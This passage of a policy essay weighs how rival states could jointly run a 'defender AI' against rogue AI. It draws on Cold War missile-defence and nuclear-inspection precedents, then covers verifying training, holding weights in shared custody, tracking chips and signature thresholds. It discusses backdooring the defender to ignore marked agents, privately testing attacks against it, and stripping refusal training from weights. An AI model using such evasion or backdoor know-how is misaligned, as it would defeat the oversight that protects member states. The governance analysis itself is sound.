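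An interagency group studied the idea and found what Poindexter called "serious deficiencies". Depending on the design, the Soviet Union might learn how to covertly keep the system from working as intended, or learn enough to develop countermeasures. Both were serious risks because the system was most likely to be used against Soviet missiles. If Soviet officers knew how the sensors distinguished warheads from decoys, Soviet engineers could build better decoys. If they helped operate the system, they might find a way to make it fail during an attack.

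The study's criteria for a sharing scheme were very hard to satisfy together. The scheme should credibly show that the United States did not seek superiority. It should also be invulnerable to circumvention and countermeasures, reveal nothing about American intelligence methods, and leave the alliances as strong as before. A scheme that told the Soviets little enough to meet the last three criteria would have given them little reason to believe that the United States did not seek superiority. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, except that here the Americans would have exposed the workings of the system meant to reassure the Soviets.

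Reagan's solution was to eliminate the missiles first, so that knowing how to beat the shield would matter less. Poindexter promised further study of shared control but thought Keyworth's version was unsuitable. Sharing information about locks for nuclear weapons had been easier, because it did not help Moscow get past an American defence.

### The Bush-Yeltsin plan of 1992

The end of the Cold War removed much of the mistrust that Gorbachev had described. On 31 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, Russian President Boris Yeltsin proposed to the United Nations Security Council a global defence system that could use both SDI and Russian military technology. In June, he and President George H. W. Bush agreed in a joint statement in Washington to work with allies and other interested states on a Global Protection System against limited missile attacks. They would explore sharing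 early-warning data through a joint centre, cooperate on technology, and examine the system's legal basis, including possible changes to existing treaties.

Conditions were also better than in 1986 because Bush had already cut SDI back to a plan for stopping at most about 200 warheads, launched by accident or by a smaller power. In the example above, a defence of that size would matter only if a first strike had destroyed nearly 98 per cent of a force of 9,000. Russia could share in it without seriously weakening its own deterrent, and both countries could treat third parties as a shared concern.

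American and Russian officials met that summer and autumn but did not resolve how far to change the ABM Treaty. Washington wanted more freedom to test and deploy, while many in the Russian military and foreign ministry wanted to keep the treaty as it was. Bush then lost the November election. Bill Clinton's administration concentrated on defences against shorter-range missiles, reaffirmed the narrower reading of the ABM Treaty, and let the talks on a global system lapse before there was an agreement to break. Yeltsin's experience was a fairly clear example of the problem Gorbachev had faced six years earlier, that a president might not be able to bind his successor. The unresolved dispute over the treaty might have ended the plan in any case.

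### Divided sectors or separate systems

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. By 2010 it was planning to defend Europe against missiles from Iran, with interceptors on ships and later on land in Romania and Poland. At its Lisbon summit in November 2010, NATO adopted missile defence of European territory as its own mission and invited Russia to cooperate. President Dmitry Medvedev proposed at the summit that they divide the work by sector. Russia would shoot down missiles that crossed its sector on the way to NATO countries, and NATO would do the same for missiles heading for Russia.

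Medvedev's plan would have made each side depend on the other's willingness to fire. It would also have given NATO less reason to place interceptors where they might reach Russian missiles. The alliance's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, insisted on two separate systems that exchanged information. He argued that NATO could not hand over its treaty duty to defend its members to a country outside the alliance. Under Medvedev's plan, some members that had been under Soviet control only twenty years before would have had to trust Russian crews with part of their protection.

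Because NATO and Russia would have separate systems, Russia wanted a legally binding guarantee that NATO's would not be used against its nuclear force, with agreed limits on the number, speed and location of interceptors that it could check itself. The United States offered a political assurance. A treaty would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, where many members opposed any limit on missile defence. At its Chicago summit in 2012, NATO declared that its system was not directed against Russia and would not undermine Russia's deterrent. It also proposed joint centres for exchanging data and planning, but each side would still have controlled its own interceptors.

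Legal guarantees would have had some value, though perhaps less than Moscow claimed, since the United States had lawfully left the last treaty on missile defence. The limits on speed and location would have mattered more, because an interceptor too slow to catch a long-range missile would remain too slow even if a government changed its policy. In March 2013 the United States cancelled the fastest interceptor planned for Europe, mainly because of cost and technology, but Russia continued to ask for guarantees. NATO suspended practical cooperation in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and the talks did not resume.

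Both sides said they were defending against the same third party, which had not been true of SDI. They still failed to agree, because Russia cared more about whose missiles the interceptors could hit than about whose they were meant to hit.

### What a shared defender would teach its members

The NATO talks are the closer precedent for a jointly controlled defender AI, since the countries sharing it would also claim a common enemy outside the arrangement. American and Chinese officials might sincerely agree that rogue AI is the target, but each side would still have to consider how well the defender worked against its own military systems. The engineers with access to the defender would be best placed to find out.

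The objection that defeated Keyworth's proposal is considerably stronger for a defender AI. A country that wanted to test decoys against a missile shield would have to launch them, and other countries could watch with radar and satellites. A country with its own copy of a defender AI could run hostile agents against it thousands of times in a private data centre, changing them after each failure and keeping the ones that got through, without outsiders seeing anything. Both sides could do this, so each would have reason to suspect the other of doing it.

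Covert interference is also a danger. A missile shield has a few kinds of target that are easy to describe, whereas a defender AI has to judge which software is hostile. A member that helped build the system could train it to ignore agents with an inconspicuous mark, and the others might never notice, because it would still catch everything else. Requiring all members to approve every update would help only if their engineers could recognise such an exception.

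Reagan's remedy has no obvious equivalent for AI. He could propose eliminating ballistic missiles because they were large, countable and used only for war or tests of war. No government is likely to give up every AI system that could attack a network, and if one claimed to have done so, the others would have great difficulty checking.

The parties could instead keep the defender's weights in one guarded place and let members submit suspicious software for judgement without getting a copy of the weights. This would slow down any member trying to practise against the defender. The system could also record each request, so a member that sent in thousands of slightly different agents would attract attention. But members without the machines would be back in Gorbachev's position, relying on the host's promise to keep providing the service.

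One advantage of software over satellites is that operators could close a gap within a few days of learning about it. A member that found a gap through honest testing could report it and make everyone safer, including its rivals, but a member thinking of leaving the arrangement would have reason to collect several without reporting them.

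## Have rivals ever run monitoring bodies together?

A defender AI would have to watch its members' networks before it could stop anything in them. Rival states have some experience of monitoring dangerous activities and materials together, but much less of acting together on what they find. The best evidence comes from joint efforts to monitor missile launches, nuclear material, nuclear tests and Iraq's weapons. For each effort, it helps to ask who staffed it, who saw the data, who could act on the data, and what ended or preserved the effort.

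### One missile-warning centre that opened and one that did not

In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in Moscow to share information about missile launches. Both countries kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes, and Russia's warning system, inherited from the Soviet Union, had gaps. A scientific rocket or a computer fault could look like an American attack. In *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, an essay from about 2001, Steinbruner points out that this was an American problem too. The United States could detect a large attack within minutes of launch and confirm it by radar, so it could credibly promise not to retaliate by mistake. Russia could not make that promise, so the United States had a reason to help Russia detect launches more reliably.

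Worry about the year-2000 computer bug led the United States and Russia to try running a missile warning centre together. Russia pulled out in spring 1999 in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but the two defence ministers revived the plan in September. Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (1999) put the cost at about $8 million, which the United States paid. The centre was at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs and had a secure telephone line to Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*. By Steinbruner's count, 18 Russian officers worked there beside Americans from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000.

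The data came from American satellites and radars (The Washington Times, 1999), so the Russians had to trust what their hosts showed them. Nobody there could launch or stop anything. A Russian officer who saw that no attack was under way could only report it by telephone. The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* reports that the officers saw no unexpected launches, though they did see Russian troops fire three short-range Scud missiles into Chechnya. Russia had dropped a proposal to host American officers in Moscow.

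The centre worked partly because it required little of either government. One country supplied the building, money and data, the centre ran for less than four weeks, and nothing happened that the officers could disagree about.

The permanent version was more ambitious. The White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000) includes the memorandum of 4 June 2000 that set up the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The center would have an American head and a Russian head with equal rights. A commission of the two defence ministries would supervise them and make decisions by agreement. Each side would report launches that its own sensors detected, giving the time, place and direction of the launch, the general type of missile, and whether there was one missile or several. Neither would have to reveal which sensor a report came from. Either could leave on six months' notice.

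The centre never opened. The two governments had agreed to split the costs equally, but they postponed the question of taxes and barred construction until they had settled who would be liable for damage. About three years after the 1998 summit, a Pentagon official told a seminar that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the building work, according to a report carried by Fox News. By June 2001 the building stood empty on an overgrown lot.

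American and Russian lawyers were still arguing over the terms of the Joint Data Exchange Center in 2008. A leaked US State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), records that the Americans wanted to insure against risks such as a drunken visitor smashing the computers or an accident in the car park. The Russians accepted that the governments would not sue each other but refused to give American contractors the same protection, because the foreign ministry could not defend that in parliament. A Russian colonel also wanted the tax exemption to cover "necessary" equipment instead of "any" equipment. The centre was still unbuilt in July 2010, a month after the memorandum's original ten-year term ran out, according to Collina's *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (2010). By then Russia's objections to American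 missile defence had added to the delay.

A car park would not have held up the warning centre for ten years if both governments had badly wanted it. They had already agreed on liability terms for disposing of plutonium, which is far more dangerous than running a warning centre. Steinbruner blames weak commitment on both sides, and an incoming Bush administration that cared more about missile defence and distrusted what Clinton had signed. But the unfinished clauses made it easy for reluctant officials to wait without anyone taking the blame for cancelling.

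Steinbruner also doubted that the centre would have worked in a crisis. Rivals would trust a shared warning system most, he argues, if both received all the sensor data at once, interpreted them with the same algorithms and were sure that neither could cut off the data. Each filter or delay leaves more room for suspicion. The Moscow centre would not have given Russia margins of error, so Russian officers could not easily have compared American reports with their own, and "several missiles" could have meant three or three hundred. This would not have mattered on a normal day, but in a confrontation, Russian commanders who feared a surprise attack would have had minutes to decide whether to believe a summary written by the country they feared. The Americans kept the data crude to avoid revealing how their sensors worked, so the conflict between reassurance and exposure that Coe and Vaynman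 describe affected even a body that only shared warnings.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, or ABACC, has lasted much longer. In the 1980s both countries had uranium enrichment plants developed in secret, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 1991 they agreed to renounce nuclear explosives, adopt a single set of rules for recording and measuring nuclear material, and create ABACC to check that both followed the rules.

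ABACC has no permanent inspectors. It borrows them from the two national nuclear authorities and sends the Brazilians to Argentina and the Argentines to Brazil. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras et al., 2021) describes how an inspection works. The inspectors first go to the agency's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro, where staff give them the plant's past records, a sampling plan, seals and measuring equipment. At the plant they compare the operator's books with its official reports, count and weigh items, measure radiation, take samples, and check seals and camera footage. How often they visit depends partly on how quickly somebody could turn the material into a weapon. The inspectors write their own conclusions, which headquarters staff review.

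If nobody can explain a discrepancy, ABACC's secretariat reports it to a commission on which the two governments have equal numbers of members. The commission tells the country concerned, which must correct the problem, and informs both governments if one has broken the agreement. It cannot seize material or close a plant. A government that was still unsatisfied could suspend or end the treaty and notify the United Nations.

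ABACC's inspections are routine and take fairly little staff time. In 2020, despite the pandemic, it carried out 114 inspections that took 889 inspector-days, including preparation and reporting, or less than eight per inspection. It has carried out more than 3,200 inspections in thirty years. Argentina had 50 sites in 2021 and Brazil 25, but visits have been split more evenly. IPS reported that in 2009 Brazilian experts made 58 visits to Argentina and Argentine experts made 60 to Brazil.

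For much of 1990, the negotiators expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants directly, a Brazilian participant recalled in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. According to *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a history of the agency, they chose a joint body instead because an Argentine official who found something wrong in Brazil would have started a quarrel between governments. A joint body could treat the same finding as a technical question. One Brazilian expert compared the joint body to cotton wool packed between two crystals.

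Two countries that run a monitoring body together could also cheat together. In the 1980s, some American and West European observers feared that Brazil and Argentina might jointly build a nuclear bomb. To address this, the two governments signed a further agreement in December 1991 with ABACC, their joint inspection agency, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. The IAEA works alongside ABACC but takes its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions. IAEA inspectors doubted ABACC's competence at first, and it took about three years to persuade them.

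Argentina and Brazil created ABACC, their joint nuclear inspectorate, after their rivalry had cooled. When a Brazilian foreign minister recommended nuclear cooperation with Argentina in 1974, President Ernesto Geisel wrote on the memorandum that the countries would first have to settle their other disputes, including one over the Itaipu dam. West German diplomats proposed a regional inspectorate that year, and the American congressman Paul Findley proposed mutual inspections in 1977. Brazil rejected both proposals. The two governments settled the dam dispute in 1979, and Brazil quietly helped Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982. Civilians replaced the military rulers in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The two presidents then toured each other's enrichment plants, and in 1990 the Brazilian president, Fernando Collor, threw a spadeful of lime onto the armed forces' intended nuclear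 test site. Inspections began in 1992.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has credited ABACC with helping to end a potentially disastrous arms race, according to the IAEA. This gives ABACC a little too much credit, since both governments had abandoned the race before it had any inspectors. But inspections were still useful, because although Argentina had good reason to trust Brazil's President Collor in 1991, it had less reason to trust everyone who worked for him. In 2005 José Sarney, Collor's predecessor, confirmed that the Brazilian military had sought a bomb to counter Argentina. A former head of Brazil's atomic agency claimed that work continued after Collor stopped it, which the government vehemently denied.

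### The hidden centrifuges at Resende

Brazil's friendship with Argentina did not make outsiders trust it. In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio, using centrifuges designed by its navy, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in both power stations and bombs. Brazil hid the centrifuges from inspectors behind screens. Squassoni and Fite report in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil wanted to protect an unusual design with two magnetic bearings, while rumours persisted that it was hiding technology secretly obtained from abroad. Some observers estimated that the plant could make enough material for six bombs a year, which Brazil denied.

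Brazil's foreign ministry answered critics by citing its record with ABACC and the IAEA since 1994 (Agência Brasil, 2004). The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* still argued that inspectors who saw only what entered and left the plant could miss a hidden supply of uranium connected behind the screen. ABACC could reassure Argentina, but governments such as those of the United States and Germany had no inspectors in it and had not spent ten years building friendly relations with Brazil.

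In October 2004, the compromise let IAEA inspectors look at the pipes and valves, where a hidden supply would have to join, but not at the parts of the centrifuges that Brazil wanted to hide. The agency accepted the arrangement the next month. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said it would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Brazil could shroud the bearings in the plant's first module but had to redesign the casings for later ones, and the agency added monitoring where gas entered and left. ABACC and IAEA inspectors still train together for visits to Brazil's enrichment plants (ABACC, October 2025).

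Inspectors at Resende could follow the uranium without seeing the mechanical part that was kept secret. A defender AI is harder to inspect this way, because the weights that a member would most want to keep secret also determine what the system does.

### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its organisation in Vienna has nevertheless been building a monitoring network since 1997. The plan calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and most of them are working. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

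Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the host country runs each monitoring station and sends the data to Vienna. International staff there analyse the data and make both the raw data and the analysis available to every signatory, so Russia, China and the United States all receive the same readings. The member states, not the staff, judge whether a country has tested a bomb. Once the treaty is in force, members will be able to request an on-site inspection, which will need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 countries on the treaty's executive council.

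This division of labour has worked well. When North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, the unfinished network picked up the explosion, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a nuclear test there. In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The head of the Vienna organisation replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, and China denied the charge. The United States could make its accusation without first persuading the organisation, so the accusation gave China no reason to leave it.

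Countries that host monitoring stations can still stop sending data. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations that sample the air for radioactivity stopped transmitting. A Russian deputy foreign minister said sending the data was voluntary. Some of the stations resumed within weeks and sent the missing readings. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to match the American position, but said it would keep its stations running.

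The network has probably lasted through such bad relations because its data reveal little. A seismometer in Siberia detects earthquakes and large explosions, which foreigners can also detect from elsewhere, and universities run thousands of instruments of their own. A country that falsified its readings would risk being caught when they were compared with its neighbours'. The Russian stations stopped sending data after a radioactive accident at a military site, the one case in which their readings might have revealed something Moscow wanted to keep secret.

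### American intelligence inside UNSCOM

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had a much harder task. The Security Council created it after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq was not a member and had accepted inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. The rivals who shared UNSCOM were the great powers on the Council, which all received its reports and could each veto new measures against Iraq. Governments lent it experts and often kept paying their salaries.

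UNSCOM destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and in 1995 forced Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme. But it had no intelligence service, and the Iraqi government employed thousands of people to deceive it, so UNSCOM relied on other governments. American U-2 aircraft took its aerial photographs. From the mid-1990s its inspectors also secretly recorded Iraqi radio traffic, hoping to hear security officers ordering others to move hidden material, and friendly governments decoded the recordings.

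In early 1999 American newspapers reported that Washington had taken over this operation and that UNSCOM received only part of what it produced. They also reported that American agents, without telling the commission's leaders, had hidden eavesdropping equipment in its system for transmitting pictures from cameras at Iraqi sites. American officials confirmed parts of the story but denied that they had used the commission to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Much of the rest came from unnamed officials and from Scott Ritter, a former inspector who had resigned in anger at American policy, so some details remain in doubt.

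The Iraqi organisation that hid weapons documents also guarded Saddam, so any recording of its communications that helped inspectors find documents could also help pilots find him. In December 1998 the inspectors left Iraq, and within hours American and British aircraft attacked targets that included the security organisations the inspectors had been recording. Iraq never let UNSCOM return after the attacks.

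The spying did not cause Iraq's obstruction, which began in 1991, but it confirmed a suspicion the Iraqi government had voiced for years. It also made it hard for Russia, China and France, which already wanted to relax the pressure on Iraq, to defend the commission. The Council replaced UNSCOM a year later with a commission whose staff were employed and paid by the United Nations. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but would get none in return. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, four months before the American invasion.

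UNSCOM depended on the United States for a skill it lacked, and the United States kept the results. The Security Council never voted to give American intelligence control of the commission. A shared defender AI could depend on one member in the same way for its computing power, its chips or the model its engineers built it from.

### The IAEA and Iran

The IAEA has about 180 member states and an international staff of inspectors. It keeps most of what they learn confidential, even from other members, and reports its findings to a 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can refer a country to the Security Council, but the inspectors can only look and report. A country can refuse individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran excluded several of the most experienced.

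On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly because Iran had not explained old traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States attacked Iran's main enrichment sites. Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, of providing a pretext for the attacks, and some claimed that the agency had passed secrets to Israel. The agency rejected the accusations, and Iran has not publicly proved that the agency leaked anything. Grossi had said during the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. On 2 July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law, and the remaining inspectors left within days.

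Iran's complaint doesn't depend on the inspectors having spied. The agency reported honestly, as its members wanted, and just afterward two countries that had already been considering an attack went ahead. A government with such enemies might reasonably conclude that admitting inspectors had not made it safer. The attackers lost something too, because the inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

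Cooperation partly recovered when some inspectors returned in August 2025, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. European governments then brought back United Nations sanctions, and in November, after another critical vote by the Board, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. The dispute was still open in November 2026, when the agency had just said it was increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Petronotícias' *Agência Atômica aprova acordo nuclear entre Estados Unidos e Arábia Saudita*. According to the same report, Grossi called the terms of a planned American nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia very satisfactory. They would allow inspections at two hours' notice, but only at nuclear facilities.

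### Does shared data outlast shared command?

| Body | Who staffed it | Who saw the data | Who could act | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Springs centre, 1999–2000 | American and Russian officers | Both, from American sensors | Each government, with its own forces | It closed on schedule |
| Moscow centre, agreed 2000 | Americans and Russians under two equal heads, on paper | Both, as processed reports | Each government | It never opened, because of taxes, liability and lack of interest |
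| ABACC, since 1991 | Each country's experts, inspecting the other | ABACC, both governments and the IAEA | Each government, by suspending the treaty | The rivalry had ended, and the IAEA provides a second check |
| Test-ban network, since 1997 | Host countries and international staff | All signatories | Each state, after its own judgment | The data expose few secrets |
| UNSCOM, 1991–1999 | Experts on loan from governments | UNSCOM, and American intelligence behind its back | The Security Council, though two members acted alone | Bombing, then reports of spying |
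| IAEA in Iran | International staff | The agency, with reports to its Board | The Board and the Security Council, though two states acted alone | War, then Iran's suspension of cooperation |

Rivals did not share command over the use of force in any of the cases in the table, so those cases alone don't show that rivals can share data even when they cannot share command. Rivals have usually ruled out shared command early. When American and Russian officials discussed cooperating on missile defence in 2010, Collina's sources told him that joint decisions on when to fire interceptors did not appear to be under consideration, and the talks failed anyway.

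Occupied Berlin is a fairer comparison. After 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France governed Germany through an Allied Control Council, whose decisions had to be unanimous. The Soviet commander walked out in March 1948 and the council stopped governing. In the same building, officers of the four powers also ran the Berlin Air Safety Centre, where they exchanged flight plans so that their aircraft would not collide. The four powers kept sharing this data for more than forty years after they stopped governing together, through the Soviet blockade of the city and the building of the Wall, until Germany reunited in 1990.

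Even so, sharing data does not guarantee that a joint body will succeed. The Moscow warning centre would have shared only data and still never opened, while UNSCOM collapsed largely over who had its data. The bodies that lasted handled information that members could check for themselves or reveal with little risk, such as flight plans and earthquake readings. A defender AI's logs would expose its members' weak points, which makes them more like UNSCOM's recordings.

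The record only partly supports a harder objection, that joint monitoring succeeds only where rivals have already made peace and so can't help those who need it most. ABACC fits the objection, since the proposals made during the rivalry all failed. But the test-ban network, which governments began building in the friendly 1990s, has so far survived a much worse relationship between Russia and the United States. Good relations may matter more for starting a joint body than for keeping it, though the Colorado centre opened within a year of a serious crisis, helped by a deadline that neither side could move. The IAEA dates from 1957, in the middle of the Cold War, and in later decades Washington and Moscow both used it because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

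This last case is encouraging for a defender AI aimed at a common danger, because two rivals can run an inspectorate for years if it mostly inspects other countries. The arrangement was much less stable for Iran, the country under inspection, and members of a shared defender would both run it and be subject to its inspection.

### From watching to acting

A joint body that only monitors has time to settle disputes. Under the Moscow memorandum, the commission could meet up to 30 days after the proposed date and take another 30 days to reach a decision, so a dispute might not reach the two governments for two months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were active in its systems for about two and a half days. A defender AI that had to wait for a committee on that schedule would respond long after such an attack had ended.

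A joint defender AI would also have to judge what its evidence means, which the test-ban organisation leaves to its members. Suppose a joint monitor examines 10,000 suspicious programs a year and wrongly classifies one in a thousand as hostile. If it can only report, the owners have to explain in ten awkward meetings what their software was for. If it acts at once, it shuts down ten lawful programs, one of which may belong to a member's air force. That member would then have to decide quickly whether the shutdown was a mistake, with the same limited trust that worried Steinbruner about missile reports.

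Dividing the work would avoid some of this. The shared body could detect and warn, much as the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in 2026 is supposed to do, and each country could shut down hostile agents on its own territory. But the members would then rely on one another to act promptly, even when a member's own laboratory had let the agents out and that member might be embarrassed to admit it.

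An intelligence service would also do more damage by taking control of a defender AI than by taking control of an inspection body. American intelligence used UNSCOM to eavesdrop, but it still needed aircraft to attack what it found. A service that controlled a defender AI could eavesdrop and attack through the same system, from inside networks that the victims had opened to the AI.

Members would therefore want to be able to cut off the defender quickly, as Iran did with the inspectors and Russia with its monitoring stations. They would be most likely to do so during a crisis with another member, when both sides had forces on alert and new military AI systems in use. If a rogue AI got loose then, the defender would be missing from the networks of the countries most likely to have released it.

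## How could rivals run one AI together without either taking it over?

Members of a shared defender AI would need more than the power to cut it off from their own networks, because one of them might secretly alter the system, copy it or turn it on another member. Joint control therefore has to cover every stage of the defender's development and use, from choosing its training data to disabling a program. Most methods for doing this come from research on verifying AI agreements, which usually assumes that two governments build AI separately and hide the details from each other. A joint project would be easier to check in this respect, because the members would own the defender together and could open its files to one another.

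### Agreeing on goals and training data

Developers already write model specifications, which describe how they want an AI system to behave. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could reassure its rivals by writing respect for their sovereignty into the specifications of American systems. MacAskill's proposed international project would go further and require a two-thirds vote on the main constraints. His draft treaty, part of Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), gives one example, a rule against loyalty to any single country or person.

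A defender's specification would also have to define a rogue system. Suppose the members call a program rogue if no responsible operator claims it. That definition works for runaway test agents, but it also covers a spy service's hacking agents, which no government would claim. The service would have to identify its agents to the other members, ask for an exemption or let the shared defender shut them down. Governments could easily fail to agree on a definition even if they agreed on the need to stop runaway AI.

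Training data raise a similar difficulty. The defender would learn to recognise hostile agents partly from malicious code that members supplied. Members could inspect this code but could not tell what others had left out, and each would be tempted to leave out its own tools. Patell and Guest notice the same temptation with weapons that fire only under agreed conditions, since each side would argue for conditions it privately knew how to fake. No method existed in 2026 for proving that a member had held nothing back, and a member that did prove it would have revealed its arsenal.

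Rivals can easily read a shared AI's specification, but checking whether the trained system follows it is much harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a few years of substantial work could probably produce systems about as capable as today's that follow agreed principles, such as refusing to break international agreements. They expect this to be far more difficult with more capable systems. Patell and Guest add that anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. An agreement on the system's goals therefore achieves little unless the members also control the weights.

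### Checking the training run

The members would next need to know that the defender came only from the agreed data and code. Confirming that both sides approved the same data is routine. They can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file that change if anyone alters it. Showing that the training run used those data is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which one side repeats part of the declared work on machines that both sides trust and compares the results, but they call such machines "a tall order".

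A sealed chip might replace the trusted machines. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose enclosing each AI chip with a second processor that has access to everything going in and out. The second processor would sign statements about the chip's work, for example that a training run stayed below a certain size or used a certain technique, without revealing the rest. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret signing key, so other parties would no longer trust its statements. It could also destroy the chip.

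Petrie and colleagues expect a highly secure version to take several years. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In February 2026, however, Patell and Guest still cited the longer estimate and described verification technology as fairly immature. Governments would also have to trust the factory. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the designs, monitoring production and taking some finished devices apart to compare them with the plans. Chinese engineers would presumably insist on doing these checks themselves, on products that American companies guard closely.

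Until such chips exist, engineers from every side could work in the same building from the first day of training. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, and a joint project could allow far more access than two rival projects would. Interviews and whistleblower protections would also help, and governments already know how to arrange both.

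A perfect record of the training could confirm that the run had used the approved data, but it would not reveal whether a few examples in that data had taught the defender to overlook one member's software. The members would have to find such a flaw by reading the data or testing the finished model. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage, and that confirming many important properties may remain out of reach even with secure hardware.

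### Keeping the weights

MacAskill's plan is to encrypt the weights and divide them among nine founding members, so that nobody can read them unless two-thirds of the founders, or six, agree. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The mathematics is well established. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret so that any k of m holders can rebuild it, but k − 1 holders learn nothing about it.

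This protects stored weights, but a defender has to run all the time, and a chip must be able to read a model to run it. Once six founders had unlocked the weights, a usable copy would sit in the memory of machines on somebody's territory. Chip makers offer a partial remedy called confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected area of the chip. According to Petrie and colleagues, the version for AI chips did not yet cover models spread over several chips, as the largest ones are, as of April 2025. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded government.

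For now, joint custody would depend mostly on physically securing the data centre that holds the AI. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitor it closely. Members could do this with guards, cameras and inspectors from every side, much as ABACC uses seals and cameras in nuclear plants. But the host government could still remove the inspectors and keep the machines.

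### Knowing where the chips are

Members would have to check that the defender's own chips had not moved, and that nobody had a large undeclared group of chips on which to run a copy or train a rival system. Inspectors could start checking the defender's chips immediately by counting them and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart also describe chips whose location can be checked by timing their answers to signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal goes there and back within two milliseconds, the chip must be less than 300 kilometres away. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the reply from a different machine.

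Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. Governments would track new chips from the few factories that make them and look for older chips through company reports, electricity use, inspections and intelligence. An executive council, at first only the two powers, would run the agreement, but each side would keep its own means of checking on the other. Letting each side do its own checks would be sensible for a shared defender AI too, because a joint inspectorate that both sides control can stall when they quarrel, which is when each most wants to know what the other is doing.

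MacAskill would place half of his proposed project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. A government that seized the machines on its soil would then get only part of the total. Half might still be enough to run the AI, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it.

### How many signatures to act?

Once the weights and machines were in place, the members would need a rule for approving each use. The simplest is a threshold, which requires a minimum number of keyholders to sign. To illustrate its effects with invented numbers, suppose each keyholder has a 5 per cent chance of being captured, meaning that somebody else can make it sign anything, and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when the others need its signature. Suppose also that each keyholder's chances don't depend on what happens to the others.

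With two keyholders who must both sign, misuse requires the capture of both, which has a chance of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. The system can act only if both are available, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so 19 per cent of the time it is paralysed. With five keyholders, any three of whom can act, misuse requires at least three captures:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 per cent

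The same formula with 0.1 in place of 0.05 gives the chance that at least three are unavailable, about 0.9 per cent.

| Signatures required | Chance of misuse | Chance of paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 10% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 19% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| Five of five | 0.00003% | 41% |

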